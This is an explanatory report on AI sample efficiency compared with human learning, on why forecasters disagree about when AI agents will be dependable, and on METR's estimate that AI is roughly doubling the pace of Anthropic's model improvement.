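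Prior knowledge therefore made at least a tenfold difference in this game. The full effect may be larger, because the players could still use what they knew about space, cause and effect, and objects that stay where they are. In a related study, researchers built basic assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program by hand, and it learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people do. This shows that good assumptions can make up for a lot of data, wherever they come from, though Byrnes objects that the program wasn't a deep-learning system and so can't show that deep learning is efficient.

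### Practicing in imagination

People can also think through what would happen before they act. In model-based RL, a program similarly learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict the results of actions it hasn't taken. EfficientZero V2 (2024) does this for games, comparing a small number of possible moves by searching through their predicted consequences. It also uses its latest model to go back over old experience and learn more from it.

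The usual test allows an agent 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score, EfficientZero V2 had a median of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43. It beat the human score in 15 of the games, but its results varied widely from game to game.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
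| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |

The wins are mostly in games that need quick reactions and give frequent rewards. The losses tend to be in games where points are rare or the player has to explore a large area, and knowing what a key or a door is for helps most in these games. Long agent tasks have more in common with the second group.

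Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing it during training. It built a model of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play and practiced inside that model. It did substantially better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. The model of the game still learned most of what it needed when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' keystrokes and mouse movements.

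Developers mostly don't train language-model agents on imagined outcomes. In programming, doing so would help little, because running the code is easy and more accurate than imagining the result. It might help when each action is slow or expensive. But the agent would first need a good model of how its customers or colleagues behave, and nobody yet knows how to build one for open-ended work.

Byrnes doesn't think these systems settle the comparison. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, played 40 million games against itself. Even if it needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important. A person who replays a memory has usually stopped paying attention to the outside world, so human replay replaces new experience instead of multiplying it. On this view, methods that save data by using far more computation are useful engineering but don't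 make AI learn as people do.

It is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with all of a self-driving car's data, because the teenager already has years of other experience. But he also points out that nobody can give a general learning program 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If such a program existed, he argues, using it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

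Patel says a teenager learning to drive uses at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than self-driving car companies, even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience. Sixteen years is about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its system, which would take about 3,600 times as long at 30 miles an hour. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads would take only about 70 times as long, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

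The car's small computer explains some of this gap. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. Byrnes doubts that a bigger computer would be enough. Nobody has run his experiment at full scale, so we can't tell from driving how much of the gap comes from missing ideas and how much from small models.

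### What does each new skill take?

For agents, the comparison with people matters more after pretraining. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas developers, by Patel's account, hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up scoring rules. Data companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic reports on company mergers.

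Patel adds that a student tries a textbook problem once or twice, while GRPO may use hundreds or thousands of rollouts per task. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used fewer, about 25 per question, but it had 208,000 questions. A student who solved 20 problems every day for ten years would get through only 73,000.

These numbers measure what companies buy, which may be more than a model needs. Wang and colleagues got most of the benefit of RL in mathematics from a single problem, though with an enormous number of rollouts. Kim and colleagues continued pretraining a small model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. By repeating the text and averaging eight models, they reached 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens. Companies also want the skill to work for millions of users with different requests, a standard that students don't have to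 meet.

People disagree about how much the experts matter. According to MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, Greenblatt thinks RL environments have improved mostly because companies learned what to build. Patel's broader claim that AI has advanced more through better data than through better learning has some support. *pretraining progress is mostly data* combined training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by 3.7. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* also suggests that most measured software progress may come from data quality. But both results concern compute efficiency, and the first comes from very small models, on which some of the most important recipe changes have little effect.

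### Does the gap delay practical agents?

A model that learns inefficiently can still be cheap to use if many people use what it has learned. Nobody would train a programmer who had to read all the public code on GitHub first, because one person can work on only one project at a time. But a model's developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, as Patel acknowledges. If teaching an agent one kind of task costs $20 million, the training adds 20 cents to the cost of each use if there are 100 million uses, but $10,000 if there are only 2,000.

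Thousands of companies do many office tasks in nearly the same way, so developers can collect examples and train on them. Agents could take over such work even if they always needed a hundred times as much data as people to learn it. People would keep an advantage where collecting the data costs more than the wages it would save, or where the work changes faster than developers can retrain the model.

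Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, involve problems far from anything in the training data. In June, Patel was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Even a small share of unfamiliar problems can make an agent hard to leave unsupervised. If someone makes 20 decisions a day and 2% of them are too unusual to have trained for, about two thirds of days will include no such decisions, but only 13% of five-day weeks will be free of them. An agent could ask for help with those decisions if it recognized them. Rabanser and colleagues found little progress on that ability, at least in general-assistant tasks.

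*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that for most valuable skills, better sample efficiency wouldn't help because the relevant data don't exist. The internet is full of advice on raising money for a company or negotiating with an armed group, but it has few records of what people did and what resulted. Training on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write well about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Programming is an exception because the text is the work itself.

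Reed doesn't expect simulation to fill the gap. A developer who doesn't understand a task can't tell whether a simulated version rewards the right things, and in a market, some information doesn't exist until real customers choose what to buy. So agents would have to learn many skills on the job. Reed admits parts of this are guesswork, and is mainly arguing against the idea that AI could become superhuman at everything inside a data center.

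Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends a version of that idea. It accepts that today's methods would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy, but predicts that AI systems doing AI research will invent a learning method as efficient as a person's. A trained network often fails outside its own field, but a learning method can carry over to others. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, and the transformer, the network design behind language models, was developed for text but also works for images and sound. With a learning method as efficient as a person's, companies could gather the data for most jobs in a few months.

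Reed doubts that anyone could choose the best learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought answers that AI would have some real tasks to check against, starting with AI research. Forethought also expects that when AI first matches people at that research, it will still be less sample-efficient than they are. Newly discovered techniques would then slow AI down for a while, because nobody would have written the thousands of tutorials and programs that today's models use to learn an established one.

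Reed is right that even a better learner can't learn from data that don't exist. But once agents start to practice on the job, sample efficiency determines how much practice they need. Suppose a person learns to handle a kind of negotiation in 50 attempts of a week each, and an agent needs 1,000 times as many. A thousand copies of the agent could make those 50,000 attempts in about a year if they pooled what they learned. It would be harder to find 50,000 real negotiations and people willing to let an agent that is still learning handle them.

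## Why do informed forecasters disagree about when agents will be dependable?

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI would probably be good enough to replace every human AI researcher by the end of 2027. Later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The two forecasts concern different milestones, which may account for some of the gap. Much of the rest comes from disagreement over whether AI is already speeding up its own development, and whether agents that do well on tasks with clear answers will soon do well on other work. None of the best-known forecasts gives a date for practical agents, meaning agents that fail rarely enough that delegating to them saves time.

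### What each forecast is about

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Their main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. Roughly, a company would choose this AI with no human researchers over the best human research team in the world with no AI. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually everything and could automate all white-collar work. The group's earlier forecasts often used the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

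Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, forecasts "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence), an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his test for it. The system must pass all such tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. This test comes closer than the other milestones to requiring dependability. The models in *Humanity's First Exam* would not pass it, because they sometimes failed questions that people find easy. Legg expects full AGI, which could also produce new scientific theories or symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI.

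Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" only for a system with all of people's cognitive abilities. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, reports in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that in January 2026 Hassabis said these abilities included the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, and that he also required physical skill. Marcus shares the definition but expects no AGI this decade.

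Other forecasts concern jobs or the economy. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. He meant agents that one could employ much like an intern, and thought it would take about ten years to fix their shortcomings. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organizations take a long time to adopt even technology that works. They could be right even if very capable agents arrive soon.

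Patel's newest forecast is in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), and Erdil's is in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate Patel published. Legg's latest figure comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* comments on the AI Futures Project's forecast and gives a slightly later one.

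| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |
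| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Marcus | Mid-2026 | AGI | Not this decade |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents one could employ | About ten years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | Economic transformation | Decades |

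Several of these people have changed their minds. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports three forecasts from Hassabis: five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May, and two or three years away in October. He has also said that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. Legg's forecast has changed much less. In December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he was still comfortable with that figure in September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

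Among those who had been skeptical, Patel's view changed the most. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In the debate two weeks later, Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

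Karpathy's change is harder to date. In December 2025, two months after the podcast, he wrote in a post quoted by Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* that new coding agents were dramatically refactoring the programming profession. The post was about programmers' work and gave no new date for AGI or for agents in general.

### How long until agents can do a month of work?

A simple extrapolation shows how the choice of data affects the date. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If an agent's time horizon is now h hours and doubles every D months, it will reach a month of work after:

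months = D × log₂(167/h)

For the doubling time D, we can use 3.6 months, which matches the growth of about ten times a year that *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) found in METR's recent data, or 7 months, which is the trend since 2019. For the horizon h, we can use Claude Mythos Preview's horizon on METR's tasks or Naam's estimate of what agents do inside OpenAI.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Date if it doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
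|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success, April 2026) | 3.4 | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| 3.1 hours (METR's tasks, 80% success, April 2026) | 5.8 | January 2028 | August 2029 |
| 16 minutes (requests at OpenAI, 80% success, October 2026) | 9.3 | July 2029 | March 2032 |

Going from the first row to the last adds 27 months at the faster rate and 47 months at the slower one. Switching to the slower rate adds 12 months in the first row and 32 in the last. So people who argue about whether progress has sped up are often arguing about the smaller of the two uncertainties. At the faster rate, about a third of the 27 months comes from requiring 80% success instead of 50%, and the rest comes from replacing METR's tasks with real requests.

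The calculation assumes that horizons will keep doubling at a fixed rate, which is what forecasters disagree about, so these dates are not forecasts. An agent with a one-month horizon at 80% success would still fail one in five month-long projects. Nobody has measured how fast the horizon for real requests grows over several years, so the last row uses the growth rate measured on METR's tasks.

OpenAI's own figures can't supply the missing rate. The success rates it reported for March and October imply that the 50% horizon would reach a month of work in mid-2029, and the 80% horizon in the early 2040s. If October's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been one percentage point lower, the 80% horizon would reach a month in about 2034, because the curve would be steeper and would reach 80% at longer tasks. If it had been one point higher, the 80% horizon would hardly have grown between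 March and October, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach a month.

The AI Futures Project has moved away from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that a serious weakness of the method is that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons should grow faster than exponentially, and the answer can change the forecast enormously. The group now prefers to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate that speedup to the level expected of an Automated Coder.

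### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to judgment?

Forecasters with early dates mostly expect AI research to be automated first, so their forecasts depend on whether AI can do the parts of research that no program can score. In February, Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who writes Planned Obsolescence, thought full automation would take a surprising amount of progress on research judgment and creativity, at which AI was still worse than people. The AI Futures Project calls this ability research taste and assumes it can be extrapolated. In its model's median run that fits the latest evidence, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

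METR's direct tests are less encouraging, because its researchers found none of the models' designs for AI evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, but the median researcher at an AI company could presumably do it better.

Progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel changed his mind. It shows that AI can find long and original arguments, which many people had doubted. But mathematics is the field where programs can check answers most completely, so this progress is weak evidence of how AI will do without such checks. AI research is harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than office work. An agent can measure whether a change makes a model better at predicting text, but choosing which large and expensive experiment to run depends more on judgment.

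### Do agents have to learn on the job?

Hassabis named several missing abilities in April 2026, including learning continuously, remembering what matters over long tasks, and being consistent. Patel had long given the inability to learn continuously as the main reason to expect slow progress, and Karpathy listed it too. If they are right, better scores on METR's tasks won't make agents dependable colleagues, because each task is self-contained and doesn't require an agent to remember earlier ones.

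Forecasters can accept this and still expect dependable agents soon, for either of two reasons. Written notes, longer context windows and frequent retraining might be good enough for most jobs, as Zvi and Greenblatt suggested in reply to Patel. Or AI researchers might invent a better way of learning, as Forethought predicts. In that case, today's weakness would barely affect the date, because AI would only need to become good at AI research. In Patel's new forecast, AI also matches the best AI researchers first, and then the best experts in other fields by 2030.

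Patel's June bet on rising demand for human software engineers could still prove correct under the new forecast. If agents make software much cheaper but still need people for part of the work, companies may hire more engineers to build more software.

### Have the gains from reinforcement learning run out?

Some forecasters expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027 as the gains from RL shrank. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted this, yet its median for AGI was only three years away. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November, though better pretraining may have hidden smaller gains from RL.

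The dispute also affects forecast dates less than it did a year ago. Forecasters who expect AI to improve its own training methods don't need today's methods to keep scaling. Their dates depend instead on whether AI is speeding up AI research.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, and held about 15 interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though with wide uncertainty.

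The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

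Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people do research and seldom did it alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

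#### What the 1.9 depends on

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and is 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

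METR itself listed other weaknesses, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look fast by comparison.

Naam also argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with companies that were ahead of it. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, although they leave open how much came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as the explanation, since a company can also spend more on researchers, data and experiments.

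Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure they gave for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them, and because developers in METR's own experiment had thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

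Even an accurate answer of 12 wouldn't mean that the company makes progress 12 times as fast, because researchers still wait for experiments to finish and share a limited number of chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if AI made staff four times as productive in every respect, Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI and employees who each did four hours' work in an hour. Redwood's author thought in April that this was very unlikely.

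#### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing and which conclusions depended on them, but readers have to trust its judgment about the rest. That judgment was not unanimous, since Chan and Huamani mention disagreements within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

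Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thought the report "is missing too much". Some critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it needs the company's permission to see anything. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free tokens from them. Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

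The redactions could hide evidence in either direction, but comparing Anthropic's public and private reports suggests that the public one was too modest. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

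#### From 1.9 to a date

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's estimate into a forecast. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November. That estimate also put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario.

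They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up of research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
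| Keep only the runs of their model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree closely, but they aren't independent. Nearly all of them rest on Anthropic's data, METR's reading of that data or reports from staff at AI companies, so a mistake in METR's estimate would move several dates at once. The last method also keeps only runs that had very low probability under the model. If the model was wrong about something else, those runs may be poor guides to what happens next. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May gives a later date. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

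The forecast is sensitive to its starting figure. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 were right for Anthropic, and AI's share were still 80%, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3. Zvi mentions that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so that result would hardly have surprised him. Much of the shift in forecasts after the report therefore depends on preferring 1.9 to 1.4, and readers can't see the evidence that would help them choose.

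Zvi accepts METR's estimate and still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are now overreacting, after failing to react to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He also notes that when growth is speeding up, a small change in the rate can change the forecast date a lot.

A more direct limitation of METR's finding for predicting dependable agents is that it concerns progress on well-specified tasks. If agents are improving at those tasks twice as fast as before, they may not be improving twice as fast at spotting their own mistakes or interpreting vague requests. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to bring the other abilities soon after it arrives. Someone who doubts that can accept METR's finding and still expect dependable agents to take a long time.

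### How good were earlier forecasts?

*AI 2027* made many predictions that people can now check. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the measurable ones had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July, as more data came in. They were grading their own work, but they published every prediction and how they had scored it. The table adds two forecasts that others made for 2026.

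| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Cotra: best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February, about 16 by April |
| Greenblatt: how much AI speeds up AI progress in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.7 times, if METR is right |

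The SWE-bench prediction was wrong by more than it looks. The best score was already 72% at the time of the prediction, so the expected rise was 13 points and the actual rise was 2.5. Respondents to a survey of forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting a score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the best model reached 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

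How accurate *AI 2027* was on time horizons depends on which prediction one uses. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The scenario did much worse in Naam's comparison on real research tasks, where its predicted task lengths were more than 100 times too long.

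Cotra's forecast, by contrast, soon looked too low. On January 14, 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of more than 15. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra then raised the guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

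The new guess may be impossible to grade, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long. Cotra foresaw this problem in the same post. The January forecast was almost certainly too low, but nobody can tell by how much.

The forecasters have moved their dates back and forth with the evidence. In November 2025, Marcus celebrated in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, no longer expected AGI in 2027. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, but by April it was mid-2028. In August, he gave the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and by November he thought it likely to arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland's median for that milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months.

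It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, and both men publish their reasons. But a median that moves three years in three months was not precise to within a year, and their new dates probably aren't either. The next large piece of evidence could move them in either direction.

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI was six to 12 months away from handling most software engineering from end to end. That period is nearly over. Agents already write most of the code at leading AI companies, but in OpenAI's figures for August to October, they completed only 25% of tasks involving its inference and serving code without human help. By that measure, Amodei's forecast is on course to be too early.
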